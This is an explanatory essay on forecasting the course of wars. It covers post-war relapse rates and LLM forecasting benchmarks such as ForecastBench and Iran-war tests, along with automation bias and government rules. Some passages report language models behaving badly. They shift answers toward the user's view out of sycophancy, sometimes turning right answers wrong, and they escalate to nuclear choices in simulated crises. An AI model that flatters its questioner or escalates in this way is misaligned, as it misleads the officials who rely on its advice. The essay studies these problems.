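Rebels backed by NATO air strikes killed Muammar Gaddafi in October 2011, and Libya held a largely peaceful national election the following July. By mid-2014 rival governments and militias were at war again, and a ceasefire did not come until October 2020.

An analyst applying the relapse rates to Libya in late 2011 could have treated the outcome as a victory, which gives a five-year risk of about 13%. But Caplan and Hoeffler found that peace after a rebel victory was hardly more durable than after a settlement, which gives about 28%. The second figure is very uncertain because they had only nine rebel victories, but it is still the better choice. Rebel coalitions often split after winning, and Libya's had dozens of militias and no common command. Barack Obama said in 2016 that failing to plan for the aftermath in Libya was probably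 the worst mistake of his presidency.

In Syria, rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham overthrew Bashar al-Assad on 8 December 2024, after an offensive of less than two weeks. In May 2025 the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, told senators that the new government might be weeks away from collapse and a full-scale civil war. Rubio was arguing for lifting sanctions, so the warning was also advocacy. The government was still in power on the first anniversary of Assad's fall, though about 1,400 people, most of them civilians from the Alawite minority, had died in massacres on the coast in March, and there had been heavy fighting in the southern province of Suwayda in July.

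Whether this counts as a relapse depends on the dataset. Under UCDP's rules, clashes between the government and an organised group would end a peace, but the massacres would count as one-sided violence, which does not. The five-year window for Syria runs until December 2029.

In December 2024 the UN refugee agency said it expected about a million Syrians to return home in the first half of 2025. The total since Assad's fall reached a million in September, roughly three months later than forecast. The agency's forecast was much more accurate than those UN planners made before the invasion of Iraq, probably because the outcome of the Syrian war was already known and the agency could ask refugees about their plans.

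### Regime change imposed from outside

In a 2013 article in *International Security*, the political scientists Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten examined 70 twentieth-century cases in which a foreign power replaced another country's government, and compared these countries with similar ones that had not had a regime change imposed on them. Intervention did not generally make countries more democratic. It helped only in countries that were already fairly rich and homogeneous and had some experience of representative government. West Germany and Japan after 1945 met these conditions far better than Afghanistan in 2001 or Iraq in 2003.

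The comparison addresses the common objection that interveners get poor results because they choose the hardest cases, but only as far as the researchers could measure what made a case hard. Their finding is only about democracy, but Downes argued in *Catastrophic Success* (2021) that regime change also makes civil war more likely, partly because it can break up the defeated state's army, leaving its soldiers with weapons and a grievance.

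For a single country, this research is better at ranking prospects than at giving a probability. A policymaker in 2002 could have used it to conclude that Iraq was a poor candidate for democracy, but not to forecast the date, scale or main parties of the insurgency. The research also applies only if the old regime is replaced. Iran's regime outlived its Supreme Leader in 2026, so a forecast based on the 70 cases would have wrongly assumed a regime change.

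### Which questions have a usable base rate

Of the outcomes that follow a war, the resumption of a civil war has the best base rate. An adviser can start from a chance of about one in four within five years for large wars, or one in three if 25 deaths a year count as a relapse, and raise the estimate if the war ended in a ceasefire or faded out. Adjustments for income, elections or the type of government are too unreliable to change the forecast much, because studies disagree even on whether these factors raise or lower the risk.

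These rates do not cover peace between states, since Caplan and Hoeffler excluded interstate conflicts. There is also no established rate for how often an invasion leads to an insurgency. The 28 conflicts that the Dupuy Institute used to forecast casualties in Iraq were all insurgencies, so they could help estimate how long one might last but not whether one would begin. There are too few precedents to calculate how often a government survives after its protector leaves. Displacement depends so heavily on how the war goes that agencies do better to plan for several scenarios and revise them as people start to move.

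## How accurate language models are on war questions

A large language model (LLM) will give a probability for almost any question about a war, including questions with no usable base rate, such as whether an invasion will turn into an insurgency. Researchers have only begun to check how accurate these probabilities are, and most of their tests cover forecasts made a few weeks or months ahead.

### How a language model produces a forecast

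An LLM learns patterns from a large body of text that ends on a date called the training cutoff. If someone asks whether a ceasefire will come by June, the model draws on what it learned about earlier ceasefires and the two governments. The text doesn't cover events after the cutoff, so developers add recent news to the question or connect the model to a search engine.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system in which a language model searches for evidence before giving a forecast. At each step the model writes down a probability, its confidence, the evidence for and against, and the questions still open. It then chooses an action, such as searching the web or looking up a data series, and revises the probability after reading the result. It submits a final probability after at most ten steps. Murphy compares this to Bayesian updating, the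 mathematical rule for revising a probability given new evidence, but the model writes each new probability without calculating it from the rule.

Two runs on the same question can end far apart, because the model chooses its words partly at random and different searches turn up different articles. In one of Murphy's examples, five runs all started at 50% and then spread out, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Murphy therefore averages five runs. Under the Brier score, the gain from averaging equals the variance of the runs:

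average score of the runs − score of the average = (1/K) × Σ (pₖ − p̄)²

Here pₖ is the probability from run k, p̄ is the average probability and K is the number of runs. Suppose five runs put the chance of a ceasefire at 20%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 70%, which averages 44%. If the ceasefire happens, the runs score 0.348 on average and the 44% forecast scores 0.314. The gain of 0.034 would be the same if the ceasefire didn't happen. But the runs have some errors in common, as a crowd of people does, because they rely on the same training text and usually much of the same news.

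Murphy's system never submits a probability below 2% or above 98%, which limits the damage from a confident mistake. The limit barely affects its scores, but it can badly overstate the chance of a rare event. If the true chance of a war turning nuclear were 0.1%, a forecast of 2% would worsen the expected Brier score by only 0.0004 but would be 20 times too high.

### Why past wars make a poor test

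Researchers can test a statistical model on a past war by leaving that war out of its data. This is very hard with an LLM, because its training text contains many accounts of the 1991 Gulf War by people who knew that it lasted six weeks. A model that gives six weeks as its forecast may only be recalling those accounts. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, cite research showing that instructing a model to pretend not to know an outcome does not reliably work. Hindsight can also enter the training text less directly. For example, a 2010 book about Iraq in 2002 will dwell on the divisions that later led to civil war.

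Researchers can avoid this by using only events after the training cutoff. But if they run the test later, the search engine may return articles from after the forecast date. Murphy filters searches by date, uses a second LLM to remove results that reveal later events, cuts off data series at the forecast date and blocks the websites that publish the answers. An audit still found information from after the forecast date in 1.5% of the remaining search results. If leaks were spread randomly, a system that read 20 results would have a 26% chance of seeing at least one, though many leaks would not give away the answer. Collecting forecasts before the events happen is safer.

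### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

ForecastBench, the best-known live test, sets 500 questions in each round. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. A program generates the other half from data sources, including ACLED's conflict records, economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia. The main measure is the Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

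Higher is better, and answering "50%" to everything scores 50.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. If the leading system, from Cassi AI, and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figures were between 14% and 16%. In a preliminary ranking based only on the data questions, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters, but the institute noted that the uncertainty ranges overlap substantially, which fits parity better than an AI lead.

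There is little human data to compare the AI systems with. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions on 21 July 2024, and 57 of their market questions have since resolved. The AI systems answered different questions, so the institute adjusts for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's. The average squared error was 0.0830 for the superforecasters and 0.1003 for the market, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173, slightly better than the market. Cassi's adjusted score is −0.0220.

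Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but several of its objections are sound. The superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. They normally work in teams, which the Good Judgment Project found to be more accurate. Some "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really questions about data. The age of the baseline matters less, since there is no obvious reason skilled people would have improved much in two years. The bigger weakness is that the models and the superforecasters never answered the same questions.

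In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, earlier than the median expert (2030) or member of the public (2033). But according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, many superforecasters thought this would mean little, arguing that AI does well on weather, sport and finance, where data are plentiful, and struggles with geopolitical questions, where data are sparse. AI systems drew level within five months of the survey, much sooner than any of the groups had expected, but that does not settle whether they are good at geopolitics.

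### Beating the market price

Good Judgment's most serious objection is that the systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus measured how much the price helps by calculating the score a forecaster would get by submitting it unchanged.

| Forecast | Brier Index on market questions |
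|---|---|
| Basic models, price not shown | 51.5 |
| Basic models, price shown | 68.1 |
| The price itself | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

The basic models lack the search tools that the leading systems have. Without the prediction market's price, they did barely better than answering "50%" every time. They would have done better by copying the price when they were given it than they did with their own forecasts.

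Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price they were shown. None scored significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Before that correction, two entries were clearly ahead of the market, Cassi and the superforecasters. Chance alone would produce about two such results among the roughly 90 entries that could plausibly have been neither better nor worse than the market.

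Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi deserve a more lenient test because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is fair for the superforecasters but less so for Cassi, which the institute singled out for its high rank on the same leaderboard. A small edge over the market is still the most likely explanation for both results, but it is not well established for either.

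Murphy's results are similar. On 400 questions from late 2025, Murphy compared the search-based system with a rule that uses no LLM and submits the market price or, for data questions, the base rate for that type of question. The system beat the rule by 4.5 index points on data questions, a clear difference, but by only 2.3 points on market questions, which could be due to chance. A war that a government is planning in secret has no market price to copy, so scores that depend on a visible price are weak evidence of how well a model would forecast it.

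Scores from different months are also not directly comparable, because the index includes a rescaling step that depends on how hard the whole pool of questions is. This step lowered the superforecasters' published score from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed.

### What the ACLED questions can show

The results on ACLED questions alone would be the most useful for judging forecasts about war, but the institute's announcement gives only a ranking on all data questions combined, and Murphy's main comparisons also combine them. A system could rank high by forecasting share prices and economic statistics well, even if it forecast conflict badly.

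The data questions are also narrow. Each asks for the chance that a number will be above a reference value on a later date, which was 7, 30 or 90 days ahead in Murphy's sample. An ACLED question is more like a monthly VIEWS forecast than a forecast of a war's course, and a system could do well on it, as VIEWS does, largely by looking up recent violence.

### Forty-two questions about the Iran war

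Li, Li and Zhou tested five models on the war in Iran, which began after the models' training cutoffs. They chose 11 turning points between 27 February and 6 March 2026 and gave each model the news articles published before each one, up to 480,000 characters. They asked 42 questions with checkable answers, such as whether Iran would try to disrupt shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, and allowed at least a week for the events to happen.

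They scored each answer as 1 minus the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so a perfect answer scores 1 and an answer of 50% always scores 0.5. The average score was 0.72.

| Theme | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Economic shocks | 9 | 0.79 |
| Outbreak and first retaliation | 13 | 0.74 |
| Escalation to new countries and weapons | 13 | 0.67 |
| Politics and leadership | 7 | 0.67 |

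Li and colleagues conclude that models reason more reliably about economics and logistics than about ambiguous politics. This is plausible, but the economic questions also look easier. One was whether attacks on oil tankers could make oil prices volatile, and another was whether gas prices would rise after Qatar stopped producing gas. Predicting whether Iran would seek a ceasefire is hard for anyone.

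The scores are also hard to interpret without a benchmark. If three-quarters of the 42 events happened, someone who answered "100%" every time would have scored 0.75, as much as the two best models. Unlike the Brier score, this measure also rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect to score 0.58 by answering "70%" and 0.70 by answering "100%". That may explain why GPT-5.4, which tended to hedge, came last at 0.63, behind two much smaller models. Li and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these scores.

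Later information also leaked into the test, although the researchers had designed it to exclude such information. For 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked, they asked whether Iran was likely to retaliate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that Iran had already fired missiles at US bases in five countries and had named Mojtaba Khamenei as its new leader. Li and colleagues' own timeline puts the succession on 3 March, and Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026) dates the official announcement to 8 March. News sites often update a page after first publishing it, so the researchers probably collected later versions of some articles. The leak did not obviously help Claude, which scored 0.81 on that day's questions, while a smaller model, Qwen 3.5, scored 0.86.

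Models also gave inconsistent answers. On 27 February, the day before the attack, all of them predicted imminent US strikes when asked about strikes. But when the researchers asked separately whether Washington might prefer sanctions or diplomacy, GPT-5.4 and the small Gemini model gave that a fairly high probability, citing reports of progress at talks in Geneva. Claude's two answers were more consistent.

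### The archived timelines, nine months later

At each turning point, Li and colleagues also asked the models how the conflict was likely to wind down and what "a realistic timeline" would be. They did not score the answers, because the war was still going on, but they published a summary for each model. The near-term answers can now be checked against the April ceasefire, which came 38 days after the war began.

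| Model | Forecast on 27–28 February | Forecast on 1–3 March | Forecast on 6 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1–4 weeks to de-escalation: too early | 1–3 weeks to a pause: too early | 2–4 weeks to de-escalation: too early by days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2–8 weeks to a ceasefire framework: hit | 3–8 weeks to a pause: hit | 6–12 weeks to a formal framework: June deal took 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2–4 weeks, a "decisive window": too early | 4–8 weeks to the end of intense combat: hit | 4–8 weeks of intense pressure: hit |
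| Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5 | 2–6 weeks to de-escalation: hit | 4–8 weeks to a pause: hit | 4–8 weeks to de-escalation: hit |

Seven of the twelve ranges fit what happened, and the other five were too early. This is a respectable result for the opening campaign, but some of the ranges are so wide that the top is four times the bottom, and some phrases are vague enough to fit several outcomes. The models may also have been repeating press reports. The articles they received included a mid-February report that US forces were ready for operations lasting weeks, and President Trump's public forecast of four to five weeks was as close to the ceasefire as most of the models' ranges.

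The longer-range forecasts were less accurate. On 6 March Gemini predicted that hostilities would cease in three to six months, or by early September. But the June agreement broke down in July, when Iran attacked commercial ships and the United States answered with two rounds of strikes, according to ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026). On 4 December CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported that US forces had destroyed two mine-laying drones within a week and that their blockade had redirected at least 163 vessels. Claude was too pessimistic about diplomacy. In early March it predicted preliminary talks only after three to six months, but US and Iranian officials met face to face in April.

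The most accurate long-range answers came from GPT-5.4, Qwen and Kimi, which on 6 March all forecast a "frozen conflict". That describes December fairly well, though the two sides are still exchanging strikes. None of the three models gave a date for the conflict's end.

### A simple regression against two older models

The largest war-specific test, in Nemkova's *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026), covers 22 countries. Nemkova asked Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o whether deaths in a country would rise more than 30% above their recent level over a 30-day period. Deaths rose that much in 132 of the 660 test cases. For comparison, Nemkova fitted a logistic regression to 11 facts about the previous month's violence, such as total deaths and whether they were rising. The regression did not include the country's name.

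Nemkova used the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and missed events:

F1 = 2 × correct alarms / (all alarms + all escalations)

The alarm counts in the table are reconstructed from Nemkova's published rates, so they may be off by a few.

| Forecaster | Alarms | Correct alarms | Share correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 256 | 78 | 30% | 0.40 |
| Llama-3.3 | 456 | 110 | 24% | 0.37 |
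| GPT-4o | 273 | 68 | 25% | 0.33 |
| An alarm every time | 660 | 132 | 20% | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.3 with event counts | 201 | 42 | 21% | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o with event counts | 154 | 24 | 16% | 0.17 |

The regression did best, though seven in ten of its alarms were false. Most surprisingly, both models did worse when Nemkova added the number of violent events in each of the three preceding months (last two rows), and GPT-4o's alarms were then right less often than random alarms would have been.

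Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into categories instead of forecasting. Llama predicted escalation every month for the seven countries with the least English-language news coverage. GPT-4o never predicted it for the four countries with the most coverage, so it missed all five escalations there. Myanmar had 0.29 articles per violent event and Israel had 63.9, a 224-fold difference according to Nemkova. Since models learn mostly from such text, their forecasts may be worse for people in wars with little coverage.

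Coverage does not fully explain the pattern. Llama also predicted escalation every month for Israel, the best-covered country, and for Ukraine. GPT-4o missed all 30 escalations in Colombia, Ethiopia, Lebanon and Syria, which had middling coverage. Both models seem to have had a fixed answer for many countries, and coverage is only one possible reason.

The LLMs also had less information than the regression. Nemkova writes that they had all the same information, but in the main test they received only the country's name and the dates. In the second test they got counts of events but not deaths, and nothing on the most recent month. A fair test of reasoning would give the models the same 11 facts the regression used. The study does show that asking a model about a country by name, without data, is a poor way to get a forecast. Contamination strengthens this conclusion, because both models'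 training cutoffs fall within the years the study covers, and any outcomes they had already learned should have raised their scores.

Llama-3.3 and GPT-4o are old models, and Nemkova did not test newer ones or any that reason at length before answering. The evidence on newer models is indirect. GPT-5.4 and its contemporaries did reasonably well on the Iran questions when they were given the news, and Murphy's system, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro, clearly beat base rates on ForecastBench's data questions. Neither result shows that a newer model would beat Nemkova's regression at spotting escalation in Myanmar or South Sudan.

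### Does asking a model to reconsider help?

Language models are often asked to review their first answer in order to improve it. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (Nemkova and Indukuri, 2026) tested this method on 310 cases in Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine. The models had to predict whether deaths in the next 14 days would exceed the recent level by more than 30%. This time they received much more evidence, including conflict statistics and the forecasts of two machine-learning models. The results below are for Llama-3.3.

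| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| One answer, no review | 0.278 |
| Free review | 0.297 |
| Review with five set questions | 0.296 |
| Choose a type of uncertainty, always take the same next step | 0.304 |
| Random type of uncertainty, with the step for that type | 0.338 |
| Choose a type of uncertainty, with the step for that type | 0.379 |

In the last method, a model would compare sources one by one if it diagnosed a conflict between them, and give more weight to the latest reports if it diagnosed outdated information. Nemkova and Indukuri conclude that reflection helps only if different doubts lead to different actions. But even choosing the action at random produced more than half of the gain, and the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

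The paper also doesn't compare the methods with a simple benchmark, such as predicting escalation every time. Deaths escalated in 65 of the 310 cases, so that approach would have had an F1 score of 2 × 65 / (310 + 65) = 0.347. Only the last method did better, and the 95% interval around its score, 0.322 to 0.436, includes 0.347. After a statistical correction, all six methods had Brier scores of 0.165 or 0.166, about the same as the 0.166 from always forecasting the overall frequency of 21%.

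The improvement also did not carry over to 12 other countries. The F1 score there was 0.260 for a single answer, 0.290 with a general review and 0.280 with the best method from the first test, and neither gain over the single answer was significant.

Newer models may benefit more from structure, though not all of them do. When Murphy had models keep written notes of their evidence, the Brier Index rose by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash, but did not rise for GPT-5.4. The notes also made the runs of both Gemini models agree much more closely with one another, which may partly explain their gains.

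### The missing test: a war's length and total deaths

None of these tests scored a forecast of how long a war would last or how many people it would kill. The scored questions had yes-or-no answers, and the conflict questions were about events 14 days, 30 days or a few weeks ahead.

An analyst could estimate a war's length by asking a model how likely the war is to end by each of several deadlines, as with market contracts. But if the analyst asks each question separately, the model might give a 30% chance that the war ends by June and 25% by September. The September figure can't be lower, because a war that has ended by June has also ended by September. The mismatched answers about strikes and diplomacy in the Iran study suggest that models could make this kind of error. Checking for such contradictions takes minutes and can be done before the war ends, so it is a sensible first test of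 any model's timeline.

Testing accuracy takes much longer, because only new wars can be used. Suppose a model gives 80% intervals for the length of ten new wars, but its intervals actually contain the outcome only 60% of the time. It would still have a 17% chance of getting eight or more right and looking well calibrated. Early scores would also rest mostly on short wars, because long wars take longer to produce a result.

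The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add questions to ForecastBench in autumn 2026 that require a range of values instead of a yes or no. If some of them use ACLED's death counts, they would test whether models can state how uncertain a future death toll is, at least a few months ahead.

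## Using an AI projection in a decision about war

A government official can ask a language model how long a planned war would last and get a fluent answer within seconds. The argument for relying on that answer is that AI systems match the best human forecasters on benchmarks, and that the benchmark questions resemble the ones leaders ask.

The claim about benchmarks is probably true, although the AI systems and the superforecasters on ForecastBench answered different questions. The claim that benchmark questions resemble the ones leaders face is only partly true. Leaders ask short-term questions during a war, such as whether a ceasefire will last the month, and a good score on forecasts 7 to 90 days ahead is relevant evidence about those. But before a war they need to know how long it will last and what its toll will be, and nobody has scored a language model on either.

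### From next month to the whole war

A model can score well on short-term questions and still be far off about how long a war will last. Suppose a war has a 5% chance of ending in any month, and a model puts the chance at 10%. When forecasting whether the war will end next month, the model has an expected Brier score of 0.0500, compared with 0.0475 for a forecaster who knew the true chance. A benchmark with 300 independent questions of this kind would have only about an even chance of detecting the difference. But the model's estimate implies a median duration of 6.6 months, about half the 13.5 months implied by the true chance.

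A leader deciding on war also asks how long it will last if the government attacks, and nobody learns the answer if it doesn't. Benchmarks mostly test forecasts of events that don't depend on what the person asking decides. Even an unbiased model would not remove the error that comes from governments choosing the wars that look short.

### When the alternative is official optimism

Leaders who ignore AI projections still act on some forecast, often from people with a stake in the decision, and an imperfect model might do better than those people. The Iran war offers some support for this. When Li and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the news available on 1 March, its answer included the risk that insurers could in effect close the Strait of Hormuz by cancelling cover for ships. Ten days later, President Trump claimed that he could end the war at will, which took no account of this risk.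 Given the news up to 3 March, several models predicted that air strikes alone were unlikely to achieve aims such as securing nuclear material. Three of the five models were soon forecasting a frozen conflict, while Trump kept promising a quick end.

A model also has no electoral stake in its forecast, and staff can record the forecast and score it later. Human forecasts are not always accurate, as Friedman's survey of security officials showed.

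However, the models' useful warnings came after the war had started. On 27 February, the day before the attack, all of them predicted a fairly quick resolution. GPT-5.4 rated an interim nuclear agreement brokered by Oman as the most likely path. A leader who consulted the models when deciding whether to attack would have found little to contradict the official optimism.

The median length of past interstate wars, 139 days, takes minutes to look up and would have been a better forecast for Iran than the official "four to five weeks". Officials' poor forecasts are a good reason to consult an outside source, but not a reason to prefer a language model to this base rate.

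### What a single figure hides

The table applies a notional war cost of $200 million a day to the lengths of past interstate wars on the Correlates of War list.

| Length | Share of past wars that ended by then | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 74 days | 33% | $15 billion |
| 139 days (median) | 50% | $28 billion |
| 261 days | 67% | $52 billion |
| 1,752 days | 93% | $350 billion |
| 3,734 days (longest) | 100% | $747 billion |

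The wars lasted 408 days on average, and a war of that length would cost $82 billion. An adviser who reports only the median cost of $28 billion leaves out about two-thirds of the expected cost. If "most likely" means the most common length, the reported cost would probably be even lower, because so many wars end within weeks.

Using the median projected cost instead of the mean can reverse the decision. A government that valued its war aims at $50 billion and cared only about the expected cost would go to war based on the median but not the mean. If it went to war, it would have to pay the actual cost, which has about a one-in-three chance of exceeding $52 billion.

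The calculation assumes that every day costs the same, although opening campaigns are usually more expensive than later stalemates. It also leaves out any insurgency that follows. For Iraq in 2003, the list would give a cost of about $9 billion for 44 days and nothing for the next eight years. A single figure for deaths is even less informative, because the largest wars dominate the average.

### How people respond to machine advice

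Even a well-stated projection can do harm if people trust it too much or too little. Researchers call relying too much on a machine's output "automation bias" and rejecting its good advice "algorithm aversion". In 2003, excessive trust in the automated tracking of US Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner and shot it down, killing those aboard.

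*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested automation bias in a military task with 9,000 members of the public in nine countries, not national security staff. Participants decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own military or an enemy, then received a recommendation from an adviser described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% among people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% among those with a moderate background, and fell to 16% among those with the most, so people with some knowledge of AI may be at greater risk of over-relying on it than those with very little.

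Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. When the AI's advice was wrong and participants could see enough of the aircraft to know it, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the civilians 18%, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores. (The paper's headline rates, 3.9% and 9.0%, are lower because they also count cases in which the advice was right.) The cadets rejected correct AI advice much more often (229 times) than they followed wrong advice (20 times).

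The cadets also switched more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when told it was still in testing (4.6%). The description made almost no difference among the matched civilians. The researchers had made the advice right or wrong at random, so the description was unrelated to its accuracy, though Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. In a real command post, that response would be sensible only if the claims about testing were true and concerned the task at hand. A vendor could truthfully describe a model as extensively tested on ForecastBench, even though that testing did not cover the length of wars.

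These experiments did not vary a stated probability, so we can't tell from them whether a president would act differently on "70%" than on "95%". The cadets could also check the shape of a wing or a tail, but nobody can check a projection of a war's length before the war. The experiments also didn't test whether people fail to act when a system gives no warning, which may be the more serious risk in war forecasting.

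### When the answer leans towards the questioner

Language models often shift their answers towards what the user seems to believe, a tendency called sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a study that found it in 58.2% of cases on medical and mathematical questions. In 14.7% of cases, the models changed a right answer to a wrong one after the user disagreed.

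Some shift may be reasonable, since a user's opinion can be evidence. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of hearing an opinion from the effect of its being the user's. It asked models for a probability with no opinion in the question, with a third person's belief that the event would happen, and with the user's own belief. On average, adding the user's belief would move a 50% estimate to about 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 60% for GPT-4o-mini and 76% for the smallest Llama model. For Claude and GPT-4o-mini, only about two points of the shift came from attributing the belief to the user instead of a third person. The tests covered how conversations end and whether actions are moral or culturally acceptable, so the effect on war questions could be larger or smaller.

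*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) explains when this misleads people. In its model, the AI's message is:

m = θ + ε + βd

Here θ is the true value, ε is random error, β is the strength of the AI's lean toward the user's view, and d is +1 or −1 depending on which way the user leans. Suppose the evidence points to a war of ten months, but the AI tells a minister who hopes for a short war that it will last six. If the minister knows the AI has taken off four months, they can add them back, but if they think it has taken off only one, they will plan for seven. Nobody has measured β for questions about war, so ministers cannot make this correction reliably.

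*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that instructing models not to defer also made them less willing to accept correct information from trustworthy sources, such as experts or textbooks. Across the leading models and instructions tested, the reductions in deference and in acceptance of correct information had a correlation of 0.87. An aide who tells the model to ignore the minister's view may also make it discount a good intelligence report. Leaving the minister's view out of the prompt is safer.

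### Language models as advisers in simulated crises

A projection of a war depends heavily on forecasting what the enemy will do, and crisis simulations show how AI models do this. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model predicted its opponent's next move and then chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, which Payne scored on a scale that reached 1,000.

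The models predicted each other fairly well in games without a deadline, where Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points on average. Some forecasts were badly wrong when time was running out. In one game, Claude was close to victory and interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then escalated and won. GPT-5.2's median peak score was 175, the level of nuclear posturing, in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. Payne warns that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession.

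Other simulations have produced less alarming results. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found that models took more risks when a geopolitical scenario described potential losses instead of gains, but they chose the most dangerous option only once in more than 700 decisions. Payne's games may have encouraged escalation because they ran for many turns and ended with a winner.

A model can also give different advice about the same crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, with every version of each question asked five times. In the crisis scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the questions. For 24%, its five answers included both a nuclear option (a threat or a strike) and a non-nuclear one. The models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising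 North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, which may partly reflect real differences in doctrine. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear choices by four to eight percentage points for three of the eight models.

The scenarios had no correct answers, so these results measure the stability of the advice, not its quality. But when a model's answers vary, staff can ask it the same question five times, report only the most encouraging answer, and present their own preference as analysis.

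Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because prompts can reduce escalation. They ran a 14-day war game with eight simulated nations, all played by one small model, Mistral-7B. Asking the model to consider ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the average escalation score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76. Asking it to balance its objectives against the risk of provoking an adversary cut the score by 28%. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are, cut it by up to 48%.

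The result is useful for anyone who wants a cautious adviser, but it doesn't make the adviser more accurate. If fewer than 50 extra words can halve the escalation, the person who writes the prompt has a lot of control over the advice, and a different instruction might increase escalation. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they did not measure whether the nations achieved their objectives. Lowering the temperature also makes repeated answers more alike, which could make an uncertain forecast look confident.

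### Government use and rules

Governments' best-documented uses of AI in war are for finding targets. Kahn and colleagues cite press reports that US Central Command used the Maven Smart System extensively in the Iran war to get information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Before 2026, 20 people in a US Army corps had used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. Israel has used AI systems to recommend targets in Gaza, and Ukraine uses several AI systems to combine battlefield data.

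There is less evidence on strategic advice. Elbaum and Panter wrote in July 2025 that the US government was already using language models for scenario planning and to suggest courses of action, though the same paper describes tools for senior officials as still under development. They do not report any government using a model to forecast the length or cost of a whole war. Little is known about how such advice affects the people who receive it, and *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) calls for research on this.

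Existing rules mostly concern weapons and the final decision to use them. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers autonomy in weapons systems. According to Jensen and colleagues, all the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, comes closest to covering advice from AI. It urges states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. A May 2025 draft from UN talks on autonomous weapons also calls for measures against automation bias.

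An official could comply with all of these and still give a president a single unexplained figure for the length of a war. Human control over the decision is a weak safeguard if the person deciding cannot judge the forecast.

### What a usable projection states

A projection that a leader can weigh should state a range with probabilities, the reference class, the assumptions that would change the result, and how far off the method's past forecasts of the same quantity were. The table shows what such a projection could have looked like on the first day of the war with Iran, using only past wars.

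| Element | Example for 28 February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Range | One chance in three that the war ends by 13 May, an even chance by 17 July, one in three that it lasts beyond 16 November, and 7% that it lasts beyond mid-December 2030 |
| Reference class | The 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003 and killed at least 1,000 combatants |
| Assumptions that would change it | Iran's government survives and the war stays between states. If an insurgency replaces it, the median for civil wars is about seven years |
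| Past error on this quantity | No long record of forecasts made at the outbreak. A more detailed model's best guess for Iraq in 2003 was 2.9 times the time to the fall of Tikrit |

The projection must also define the end of the war and, if it covers deaths, which deaths it counts.

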